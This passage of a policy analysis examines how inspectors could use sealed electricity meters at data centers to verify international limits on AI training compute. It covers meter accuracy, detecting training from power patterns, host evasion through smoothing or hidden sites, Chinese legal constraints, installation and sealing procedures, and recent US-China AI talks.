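A clock error moves recorded energy from one interval to another without changing the total. If two meters' clocks differ by 10 seconds when the load jumps by 40 megawatts, their readings for that interval will differ by 0.11 megawatt-hours. At a 130-megawatt site, this is about 0.3 percent of a 15-minute reading. Inspectors who compare meters would have to keep the meters' clocks closely aligned.

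The meter, clock, signing unit, storage and backup battery should sit inside one tamper-indicating enclosure, which the inspector supplies. The instrument transformers would stay in the host's switchgear, so inspectors would have to seal the transformers' covers and terminals and protect the unsigned signal on its way to the meter. A signature can't reveal an error in a transformer's ratio, so inspectors would also have to test the transformers, and test them again after any replacement.

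Inspectors could avoid the host's current transformers by fitting their own sensor around the cable. Kimpson measured the supply to a single chip with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that wraps around an intact conductor. But the coil measured only current, and calculating power also requires voltage. On a high-voltage supply, inspectors would probably still take the voltage from the host's transformers.

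### Where to put the meters

Inspectors could place meters at the grid connection, on the feeders that supply each building or hall, or at the power distribution units (PDUs) that supply the servers. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole site. Measuring individual chips precisely could require redesigning the servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

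The table compares three placements for a site with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers. The number of feeders is an assumption, based on about 2.5 megawatts each.

| Placement | Meters needed | What they cover | What the readings expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One to a few | Everything the grid supplies, but not generators on the site | The site's total load |
| Building feeders | About 60 | Each hall and cooling plant separately | How the host divides work among halls |
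| Server PDUs | Several thousand | The servers on each unit | When particular groups of servers are busy |

A meter close to the servers may still measure more than the power used for computing. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes a rack whose power distribution units supplied both an eight-chip server and a heat exchanger in the rack's rear door. Inspectors would have to check what each unit powered, and check again when the host rearranged its racks.

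Readings from meters at two levels can be checked against each other. *Green500* (2026) describes how the operators of Kuma, a cluster with 336 H100 chips, measured its power for a ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers. They took readings from the power distribution units (PDUs) in each rack and, at the same time, from separate meters on the power rails above the racks. At a declared site, a feeder's reading should exceed the total from its PDUs only by the small losses between them. A larger difference would point to an unmetered load or a faulty meter, much as the three-pipe balance in the Russian uranium plants could expose a diversion. The Kuma operators were measuring their own cluster, so their work shows only that measuring at both levels is practical, not that it would detect deception.

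Feeder meters look like the best starting point because they measure cooling and computing separately, and inspectors could install and maintain 60 of them. Metering every server would be a much larger task. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would fill about 2.5 million servers at eight chips each. Instead of metering every server, inspectors could install PDU meters in a random sample of racks to check that the feeders supplied what the host had declared.

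### The balance at the metered boundary

The metered boundary is the line around a facility at which inspectors mean to measure every path for electricity. Over any period, the energy on the two sides of this equation must be equal:

grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge = computing load + cooling + losses + battery charging

The table gives an invented example for one day, with a computing load of 130 megawatts.

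| Energy supplied | Megawatt-hours | Energy used | Megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | 3,600 | Computing load | 3,120 |
| On-site generation | 120 | Cooling | 480 |
| Battery discharge | 60 | Losses | 110 |
| | | Battery charging | 70 |
| Total | 3,780 | Total | 3,780 |

In this example, cooling and losses add 19 percent to the computing load, but real sites vary. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) reports that Microsoft's data centers mostly use between 1.15 and 1.3 times as much electricity as their computing equipment. If inspectors knew only this range, a reading of 160 megawatts at the grid connection could correspond to between 123 and 139 megawatts of computing. The difference is enough to run about 12,000 H100 chips, so separate meters on the cooling plant would be very useful. The paper also assumes that storage and networking need a fifth as much power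 as the computing, so even a perfect figure for the computing equipment would include substantial power used by equipment other than AI chips.

The agreement would have to specify exactly where the boundary runs and what each declared figure means. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) discusses a small computing site with a stated power of 180 kilowatts, which it infers was the design capacity of the wiring, including room to expand. The computing equipment needed about 54.5 kilowatts, and the whole site should have drawn about 68. A host could truthfully declare its wiring capacity and still give inspectors a figure more than twice the real load.

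An unmetered battery that charges from the metered supply would distort the hourly figures but hardly change the monthly total, because it only moves energy from one hour to another. An unmetered generator adds energy that the grid meter never registers. Inspectors could also check on generators in other ways, such as tracking fuel deliveries, since a 10-megawatt diesel plant running for a month would burn nearly two million liters.

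### Meter error and missing supplies

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The chip itself uses about 0.7 kilowatts of this, and the rest powers the server around it.

Suppose the current transformers, the voltage transformers and the meter each have an error of 0.2 percent, and the three errors are independent. Because power is the product of current and voltage, the percentage errors combine like this:

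√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.35 percent

On a 130-megawatt load, 0.35 percent is 0.45 megawatts, the draw of about 350 chips.

Whether 350 chips matter depends on what the agreement prohibits. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Others set the limit at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup>. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, 350 of them would take about 66 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations and about 180 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. A meter accurate to 0.2 percent is therefore easily good enough for the loosest limit, but not quite good enough on its own for the strictest.

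Newer chips will let a host do more computing within the same meter error. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips draws up to 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 0.45 megawatts would run only about 250 of them, but each does far more computing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, 0.45 megawatts would support ten times as much computing after five years.

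Errors in the same direction add up instead of partly canceling, as independent errors do. In the example they would come to 0.6 percent, or 0.78 megawatts, enough to power 600 chips. Adding meters doesn't reduce an error they all share. Ten equal feeders with independent errors of 0.35 percent would give a total accurate to about 0.11 percent, but if the transformers on all ten came from the same badly calibrated batch, the total would still be off by the full 0.35 percent, however long inspectors watched. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using equipment from several makers and calibrating it against their own standard.

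An unmeasured supply would matter far more than meter error. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 10 unmetered megawatts could run about 7,700 chips, 22 times as many as the meter error in the example could hide. A more accurate meter wouldn't detect that supply, and the balance might not either, because an unmeasured supply that feeds an unmeasured load leaves both sides of the equation unchanged. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the metered power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. If inspectors have to choose, they should spend money on checking the site's boundary for unmetered supplies before buying a more accurate meter.

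### How much computing a reading implies

The simplest use of a meter reading is what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. Inspectors calculate how much power a site should draw from the number and type of chips the host has declared, then compare that figure with the actual draw. An unexplained surplus could mean undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method becomes difficult when a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips and other kinds.

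A meter is most convincing when the declared load is close to zero. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an H100 drew 72.5 watts when idle and 696 watts in a stress test. If a host declared that it had switched off a hall of 10,000 H100s, a meter on the hall's feeder should read almost zero. If the chips were still on, they would draw about 0.7 megawatts when idle and about 7 megawatts when busy, not counting the rest of the servers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe switching chips off, and continuously checking that they stay off, as an option when inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing.

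When the chips are working, inspectors need compute accounting, which compares the computing a site could have done with the computing it has declared. This is difficult mainly because a program's utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed it achieves, can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Some programs also repeat calculations instead of storing the results, so the chip performs more operations than the AI model requires. Baker and colleagues set out three methods of compute accounting.

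1. Inspectors count the hours for which chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently:

   chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

2. Inspectors estimate the total operations from power and other measurements, and allow for a limited amount of repeated calculation:

   operations accounted for = declared model operations × (hardware utilization / model utilization)

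   Hardware utilization includes repeated operations, and model utilization leaves them out.

3. Inspectors count the active chip-hours and check whether the power pattern fits the declared work:

   chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the expected physical signature

Counting chip-hours may not distinguish a secret project from inefficient software. Suppose meters show that 100,000 H100s were active for all of a 30-day month, which makes 72 million chip-hours. The host declares training that required 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If inspectors assume 50 percent utilization, each chip performs 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so the declared work accounts for 61 million chip-hours. The other 11 million could have gone to a large secret project. But an honest host whose software achieved only 42 percent utilization would have needed all 72 million for the declared training.

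Inspectors can't simply assume a lower efficiency, because a host that exceeded it would have hours to spare. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar sites achieve, and offering an inefficient host technical help. The host might not want foreign experts improving its training software, but better efficiency would lower its power bill.

### Why energy alone cannot settle the question

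To estimate operations from power, inspectors need to know how much energy each operation takes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the data. One kilowatt-hour could therefore correspond to anywhere from about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

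They then calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter would be unable to rule out, even if inspectors had confirmed that the declared work ran in its declared number format. They call this β and express it as a share of what the chip could do in that format. It is the smaller of two quantities:

*h* × (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) / *r*<sub>hidden</sub> + *b*

(1 − *h*) × *γ*

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity the declared work uses, *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy each declared operation might take, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation might take. The quantity *b* allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and *γ* is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. The upper line limits hidden work by the energy available for it, and the lower line limits it by the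 time left on the chip.

The measured values were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules for the three energies, about 0.26 for *b*, and 2 for *γ*. When declared work uses 42 percent of capacity, both lines equal about 1.16. The meter's readings then cannot rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done at full capacity in the declared format.

This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that everything favors the host at once. In an actual test, though, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of programs that could not have been distinguished by energy readings alone. Both programs in each pair drew the same total energy, but one did extra work equal to as much as 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

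More information narrows the range. If inspectors reran the declared work on their own chips and measured the energy it used, β would fall to about 0.34, but only if they also knew how fast the host ran its chips. No method of checking that speed is ready for use, and without knowing it, β stays close to 1. If any hidden work is assumed to resemble two realistic AI workloads that the researchers measured, β falls to 0.071, and a tighter limit on idle power lowers it further to 0.059.

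If 0.059 also held for a site with 100,000 chips, the site could hide work equal to the full capacity of 5,900 chips, compared with 350 for the meter error. This comparison is rough because the researchers tested single A100s using the chips' own energy counters and leave open how to extend the calculation to a whole site. It still suggests that converting energy to computing adds much more uncertainty than the meter does.

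### Telling training from other work

A meter that records how power changes from moment to moment can give inspectors evidence about the type of work a data center is running, which is the basis for checking physical signatures. Several tests of the idea published in 2026 gave encouraging results for single chips but less certain results for whole sites.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports measurements from a current probe on the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models new to it. Training was recognizable mainly because, in each step, the chip draws noticeably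 less power while updating the model's parameters than during the calculations before and after.

They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The software still caught at least 99 percent of the samples for three of the disguises, though it had not learned from examples of the one being tested. It caught only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, until an additional rule raised this to at least 98 percent. The chip's own counters can also reveal training, but software the operator controls reads them and could replay old values.

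Kimpson took the reverse approach, using software that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. On one H200 chip, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many for inspectors to investigate individually.

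The method also depends on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle chips out of the recordings, the alarm was on for almost all the idle time, an error inspectors would quickly notice. If an operator ran prohibited training while inspectors made the recordings, the software could later miss such training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would need to control the recording session closely. They could also run known training afterward to see whether the alarm came on, but this wouldn't expose every corrupted recording.

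A meter at the grid connection or on a feeder can't pick out individual chips, but a large training run makes the whole site's power rise and fall. Thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated data, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

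The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to about a third with one reading a second or with one-second averages, so the meters on Kuma's power rails, which gave one-second averages, would have been too slow. Ordinary billing data, with one reading about every 15 minutes, would be useless for this purpose.

A 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about three alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues lowered the rate to about 0.1 percent per day by combining a whole day's readings into one test. The combined test still caught 87 percent of simulated runs within a day against the most effective disguise they found. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 percent more computing.

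These results come from a model of a data center because measurements from large sites are proprietary. The part of the model that covers inference has not been compared with real data. The software infers training from a rhythm in power use, but processing a large batch of requests can produce a similar rhythm, as can some hardware that controls power. If the agreement allows small training runs, inspectors would also have to work out whether the rhythm came from one of those.

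### Power-smoothing hardware

Honest hosts may have good reason to remove this rhythm, because a load that swings by tens of megawatts every second can cause problems for the grid. They may install batteries or other storage to smooth the load. If the storage is large enough, a meter on the grid side will show a nearly flat line whether or not the chips are training.

In the simulations, smoothing that halved the swings at the rhythm's frequency reduced detection by at most 2 percentage points. Reducing the swings by 90 percent or more, at the frequencies where training is most likely, cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent.

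If a data center uses energy storage to smooth its power draw, inspectors can put a meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still varies. They could also meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training to keep the supply flat. Both options are harder if the storage is inside the racks, because the meters would have to go there too. Smoothing has little effect on total energy use, apart from some losses in the storage, so inspectors could still use the grid meter for the energy balance. The agreement should require the host to declare smoothing equipment before inspectors decide where the meters go.

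### What detailed readings would give away

Inspectors can also learn more about the host's work from the features that help them recognize training. Gargiulo and Kulp list studies in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of AI models, and users' text, from side channels such as magnetic signals near the chips. A meter at the grid connection measures the combined power use of thousands of servers, so a spy would learn much less from it. The risk depends on where the meter is and how often it takes readings.

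| Readings | What inspectors could learn | What else they might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Daily totals | Energy use, for compute accounting | How busy the site was |
| Every 15 minutes | When halls are active or idle | Patterns of demand, and outages |
| At least two a second | Whether a large training run is likely | When the run started, slowed down or stopped |
| Thousands a second, at the chip | The type of work on that chip | Phases of each training step, and possibly details of the model |

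A rival company could use even two readings a second to learn how long a competitor's training run had lasted and how often it had broken down.

The meter could analyze its own readings, as the enrichment monitor in Iran did, and send out only the daily energy total and whether it had detected a training rhythm. This would worry the host less, though the host would still need assurance that the signed messages contained no hidden information. But inspectors could not re-examine the detailed readings after a disputed alarm, and with several false alarms a day they would probably want to.

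The detailed readings could instead stay on site in sealed storage. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the instruments' records there under the host's supervision, and that the host examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorized functions. This protects the host well but lets it withhold the data, as Iran did. A reasonable compromise would be to send signed daily totals out automatically and keep only the fast readings on site.

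### Sites the host has not declared

Meters at declared sites cannot detect undeclared ones, so a host could accept a perfect meter at every data center it declared and still train a prohibited model at a secret one.

The wider electricity system would be only limited help to inspectors looking for hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. A utility would notice such a customer, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The host would also control the utility's records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 such chips if the host tried to hide them.

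Scher and Thiergart also expect that developers will be able to spread a training run across many sites, such as 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each, so a secret project would not need one large building. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, each data center would need only 6.5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onward, since relatively few companies make them, instead of relying on finding the buildings.

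Meters can help slightly with tracking chips. If a host moved 10,000 H100s from a declared site to a secret one, the declared site's idle load would fall by about 0.7 megawatts, which a feeder meter could easily detect. But other equipment could draw the same power, so inspectors would still have to go in and count the chips.

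## Approving, installing and servicing foreign meters where the state controls the grid

In many countries the state owns the cables, substations and control rooms that supply a data center, as well as the meter used to bill it. In China, two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run almost the whole network. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which limits its use between adversaries. They are discussing the search for hidden sites, where inspectors may have only the utility's figures. At a declared site, inspectors can measure the power themselves if the host lets them install a meter and does not interfere with it.

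### What control of the grid changes

A state that runs the grid can alter the utility's records at will. It owns the substation, so its technicians hold the keys to the switchgear cabinets around the instrument transformers. Because it schedules outages, it can choose when someone has a reason to open those cabinets. It also runs the laboratories that certify meters, and its guards can stop inspectors at the gate.

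If 660 amperes flow through a conductor with an accurate sensor around it, the inspectors' meter will record 660 amperes, whatever figure the utility enters in its database. False records may even help the inspectors, because a bill that disagrees with a sealed meter gives them something to investigate. The state's physical powers are a more serious problem, since it can build a second supply, interfere with the transformers, or keep inspectors from checking either.

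Inspectors could also check the meter against the grid's frequency, which the grid's owner would find hard to fake. The frequency drifts slightly from second to second, in almost the same way everywhere on a connected network, and forensic analysts use this pattern to date audio recordings that picked up mains hum. If the meter stored the frequency with each reading, inspectors could compare it with a recording from their own embassy or consulate. A match would be good evidence that the meter was connected to the live grid at the recorded time, though not that it measured the current correctly. The embassy or consulate would have to be on the same network as the data center, and China and the United States each have several.

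### Chinese rules on meters and data

Under China's ordinary rules, the state would decide whether an inspector's meter could be used. The Metrology Law (2018 version) requires official bodies to test listed instruments, including electricity meters, that are used in trade, safety, medicine or environmental monitoring, and nobody may use one that has not passed. An inspector's meter would not be used for billing, so this rule might not apply, but the manufacturer would probably still need Chinese approval of the design before importing the meter.

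Article 21 of the same law would matter more in a dispute over an instrument's accuracy, because the result of a test against China's national or public measurement standards prevails, and the state controls those standards. Under Article 31 of the Electricity Law (2018 version), a customer's consumption is what an officially approved meter has recorded. An agreement would therefore have to provide that the inspector's readings count for the agreement's purposes and that a joint body settles disputes about them. The utility could keep billing from its own meter.

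Chinese law may also restrict sending readings abroad. Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as such a body. The same article directs Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to treaties or the principle of reciprocity, so a treaty could settle the question.

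Under rules issued in March 2024, Chinese companies must also pass a security assessment before they export "important data". They need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told them it is or announced it publicly. The government could therefore interrupt a live feed without breaking its own rules by declaring that power readings from AI data centers are important data. To prevent this, the agreement should list exactly what the meter sends and record both governments' approval for as long as the agreement lasts.

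### How power companies share meters

Electricity traders have long had to rely on meters in someone else's substation. Under the standard contract that the U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission adopted in 2003 for connecting large power plants, for example, the grid company owns the main meters and must test them at least every two years. The plant's owner may send someone to watch the tests and may install check meters at its own expense.

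If a test shows an error of more than 2 percent, the grid company corrects the past readings using the check meters. If there are no check meters, or nobody can tell when the error began, it corrects the readings for the most recent half of the time since the last test. In that case, if a meter were found to read 3 percent low 200 days after its last test, the company would correct the last 100 days of readings.

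Power purchase contracts and agreements for cross-border lines commonly also require joint seals. Each party keeps a meter, both parties seal both meters, and neither may break a seal without inviting the other to attend. Chinese grid companies trade power with Russia, Vietnam and other neighbors, so they should be familiar with such arrangements. Inside China, the utility seals a customer's meter after installing it and has the customer sign for the work.

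Inspectors could copy the joint seals and backup meters used in cross-border electricity trade, but they would need tighter tolerances. An error of 2 percent at a 130-megawatt data center is 2.6 megawatts, enough for about 2,000 H100 chips. Traders can also pay for a metering error later, and they can usually wait because the buyer and the seller both lose if the trade stops. Each country on a cross-border line can keep a meter at its own end, but an inspector at a data center controls neither end of the line, so access matters far more.

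### Installing the meters

The best time to check the wiring is during construction, while the cable trenches are open. The host gives the inspectors a diagram of every supply, and they follow each cable from the substation to the halls and photograph it before the builders cover it. At an existing site, they would have to wait for a planned outage. They could then ask the host to disconnect all the metered supplies and isolate the declared generators and batteries. Anything still running would have another source of power. Data center operators often cut the power before opening a site to test the backup systems, so this test would be easy at a new building but very disruptive at one in use.

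Both governments would also need to agree on a design. Baker and colleagues recommend that every party use the same simple, open design, which both sides would examine and perhaps develop together. They suggest letting the host oversee manufacturing and scan the finished devices. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, adds that states cannot really make agreements about such technology without precise standards. Buying standard products may not be enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 paper on checking where chips have gone, notes that cameras of the kind the IAEA uses are not commercially available. It identifies an ordinary security camera with some of the necessary cryptographic features, but could not confirm that the camera embeds the time and place in its pictures.

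Each side would then take some of the meters apart. Suppose the inspectorate delivers 100 identical meters, of which technicians will install 60 and store 20 as spares. The host picks ten at random on arrival and searches them for hidden transmitters or memory. The inspectors pick another ten after the shipment passes through customs and storage, and look for alterations.

If someone had altered 20 of the 100 meters, a random sample of ten would include at least one altered meter about 90 percent of the time. The chance falls to 42 percent with five altered meters and 10 percent with one. Taking ten meters apart would therefore probably expose widespread tampering but would probably miss a single altered meter. The host would still have to control what the meters can transmit, and the inspectors would still have to check the installed meters against one another.

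Technicians from both sides should be present when the meter goes in. Once they have connected it, each side applies its seal to the meter's enclosure and to the covers of the instrument transformers, and both keep photographs of the seals. The host's seal protects the host against a claim that its staff let someone in, and against an inspector who opens the enclosure alone.

For calibration, the two governments need a standard that neither controls alone. China's National Institute of Metrology and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology belong to a 1999 arrangement under which national laboratories compare their standards and recognize each other's certificates. The governments could send a portable reference meter to both laboratories and to a third country's. If two laboratories found an error of 0.01 percent and the other found 0.5 percent, they would know which result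 to question. They would then keep the reference meter under joint seal and use it to test the installed meters on site. The instrument transformers would need a separate test.

If the inspectors also want to recognize types of work from fast readings, they should themselves choose the work used for the reference recordings. In Kimpson's test, the software completely missed one kind of hidden training because prohibited training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold.

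### Repairs and replacements

Meters will fail, and a replacement that has to clear customs could take weeks. Storing spares from the original shipment near the site, under both sides' seals, would avoid most of the delay. When a meter needed replacing, the two sides would pick a spare at random. If the old meter still worked, they would run both for a day and compare the readings.

The two sides could then disagree about what happens to the old meter. The inspectors will want to take it home and look for tampering, but the host does not want the detailed readings in its memory to leave the site. One solution is to remove the storage card in front of both sides, keep it sealed on site and let the inspectors take the rest.

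The host's own maintenance also needs rules, because replacing an instrument transformer can change every later reading. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that requires 14 days' notice before a state moves AI chips and lets inspectors watch the move. In an emergency, the state may move them first and report as soon as it can. The same rule would suit work on the switchgear, since electricians should be able to respond to a fire without waiting for an inspector.

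### Power for the meter

If the meter draws its power from the circuit it measures, the host can't switch the meter off without also cutting power to the chips on that circuit, unless it tampers with the meter's connection. If the host powers the meter from a separate outlet, it can switch the meter off while the chips keep running.

The meter still needs a backup battery to run the clock, protect the cryptographic keys and record any attempt to open the enclosure. The battery has to last at least until inspectors can reach the site, including any time the parties spend arguing about access. A meter that uses 5 watts would need 3.6 kilowatt-hours to last 30 days, which means a lithium battery weighing perhaps 25 kilograms. That is practical, but the host's safety engineers would have to approve a large battery inside the switchgear room.

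### On-site data and live transmission

A live feed would tell inspectors about a problem within minutes, but it may also make the host fear leaks and sabotage. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who can send a message to many connected devices at once could use them for an attack, and suggest keeping such devices off the internet. Sending out only daily totals and keeping the fast readings on site would ease both fears.

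Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for monitoring data center networks that would also let inspectors check a meter's stored readings. The detailed data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The inspector receives only hashes, which are short strings of digits calculated from the data, and any change to the data would change them. The inspector can later pick some hashes at random and ask the host to load the data behind them into a secure on-site system for checking. The host fails the check if it can't produce matching data.

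A meter taking two 100-byte readings a second would store about 17 megabytes a day and send a 32-byte hash. It could send the day's energy total in the same message. The host would hold a copy of the readings, so it could calculate the hash itself and confirm that the hash concealed nothing. Cankaya would also have the host receive the outgoing signal and resend it with different timing, to remove any message hidden in the timing. A splitter in the optical cable would return a copy of the signal to the inspector's device, which could check that the host had not changed the content.

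The host could still withhold the readings, as Iran did with the camera recordings, but it would have trouble blaming the inspectors if the data did not match. Daily messages also limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. For a meter, this arrangement seems better than a full live feed or a sealed recorder that inspectors open every three months.

### Outages, broken seals and refused access

The deadline for restoring lost readings should depend on how much computing the agreement allows. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under six hours, 10<sup>25</sup> in 2.3 days, and 10<sup>27</sup> in about 230 days. A two-day deadline would therefore be just short enough for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but newer, faster chips would require a shorter one. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would leave time for a proper investigation.

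Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Their draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours from an international airport, but the host of a large site could finish a prohibited run in that time. No realistic deadline for their arrival could prevent this, so the host would have to switch off the affected hall as soon as the readings stopped, or inspectors would have to live nearby.

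The table suggests rules for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

| Event | The host's first duty | Substitute inspection | After 48 hours without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing readings | Report the cause and protect the stored data | Inspectors fit a portable sealed sensor and collect the stored readings | The host switches off the affected hall |
| Broken or damaged seal | Keep the cabinet closed, except in an emergency | Inspectors test the meter and transformers, and replace the meter if in doubt | The host switches off the affected hall, and readings since the last good check become provisional |
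| Refused access | Explain the refusal in writing and offer another time | Inspectors from a third country that both sides accept make the visit | The host switches off the site, and the refusal counts as a violation |

A substitute inspection can show what the site is doing now but can't recover the lost readings. Inspectors could fill part of the gap using other meters, cooling plant records and records of generator fuel deliveries. For the rest, the agreement could borrow the traders' practice of filling gaps by a fixed rule and assume that the chips ran at full speed, so that the host would gain nothing by losing data. The inspectorate should add up the length of all the gaps, because an operator can pause a training run after one gap and resume it during another.

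Most meter failures will probably be accidental, as with the IAEA's instruments. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but that a cheater could blame a malfunction if they never suspected cheating. He calls for an agreed series of steps, each revealing more information, that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

Refused access is different because the host has made a decision. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as both a violation and a sign of a more serious one. Inspectors would then not have to prove what happened inside a building they could not enter. Applying this rule to a host that keeps inspectors out during a flood or an attack would be unreasonable, so the agreement should excuse genuine danger but still require the host to switch off the chips where it can.

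### Current proposals and trials

Several proposals include sensors or inspectors, but none describes the arrangements for a foreign electricity meter in detail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists tamper-detecting power meters among the devices that states could add to existing data centers. These would report the chips' energy use and whether anyone had interfered with the meter, but would reveal nothing about the content of the computation. The experts disagreed widely about whether verification hardware in general could work between states. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

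Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines purpose-built verification hardware in data centers with a separate data center, checked by both sides, where computers can analyze secret data without revealing it. Scher and colleagues instead begin with continuing physical access to the chips, because they expect secure features inside the chips to take years. In their draft, they also ask states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, which would make a meter's readings easier to interpret.

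*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection by human inspectors as deployable today, but notes that it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Unattended meters could fill the time between visits. Cankaya doubts that measuring total computing would be enough to catch covert AI development and wants evidence about each task. He also doubts that seals alone can stop a capable state, and expects the equipment to need cameras, sensors or guards. His draft leaves open how to install his network devices securely and power them.

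Trials so far have tested only parts of the problem. Kimpson's probe for measuring electric current ran on one chip at the company Amodo Design, in a building not controlled by a hostile host. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the participants inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from several organizations. This method helps with analyzing secret readings, but Harack warns against relying on the current version of the technology to keep secrets from a major power. No published trial appears to have put one state's sealed meter in another state's data center.

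### The American-Chinese talks

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not publicly discussed instruments. China's commerce ministry announced on September 24, 2026, that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The next day, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The announced terms do not provide for inspections.

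On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S.-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

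President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen. On November 19, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An electricity meter could not check such a promise. It would be useful only if the governments agreed to limit computing, and they have announced no plan to do so.

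### Chinese meters in American data centers

China would almost certainly ask for the same rights in the United States, as the Soviet Union did when it sent inspectors to the Hercules plant in Utah. American officials have already treated foreign grid equipment as a security threat. In May 2020, President Trump issued an order restricting power equipment from foreign adversaries, including meters and instrument transformers. President Biden suspended the order in January 2021, but concern about Chinese equipment has continued. Udinmwen reports that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies even as the two leaders reached their understanding in Shenzhen.

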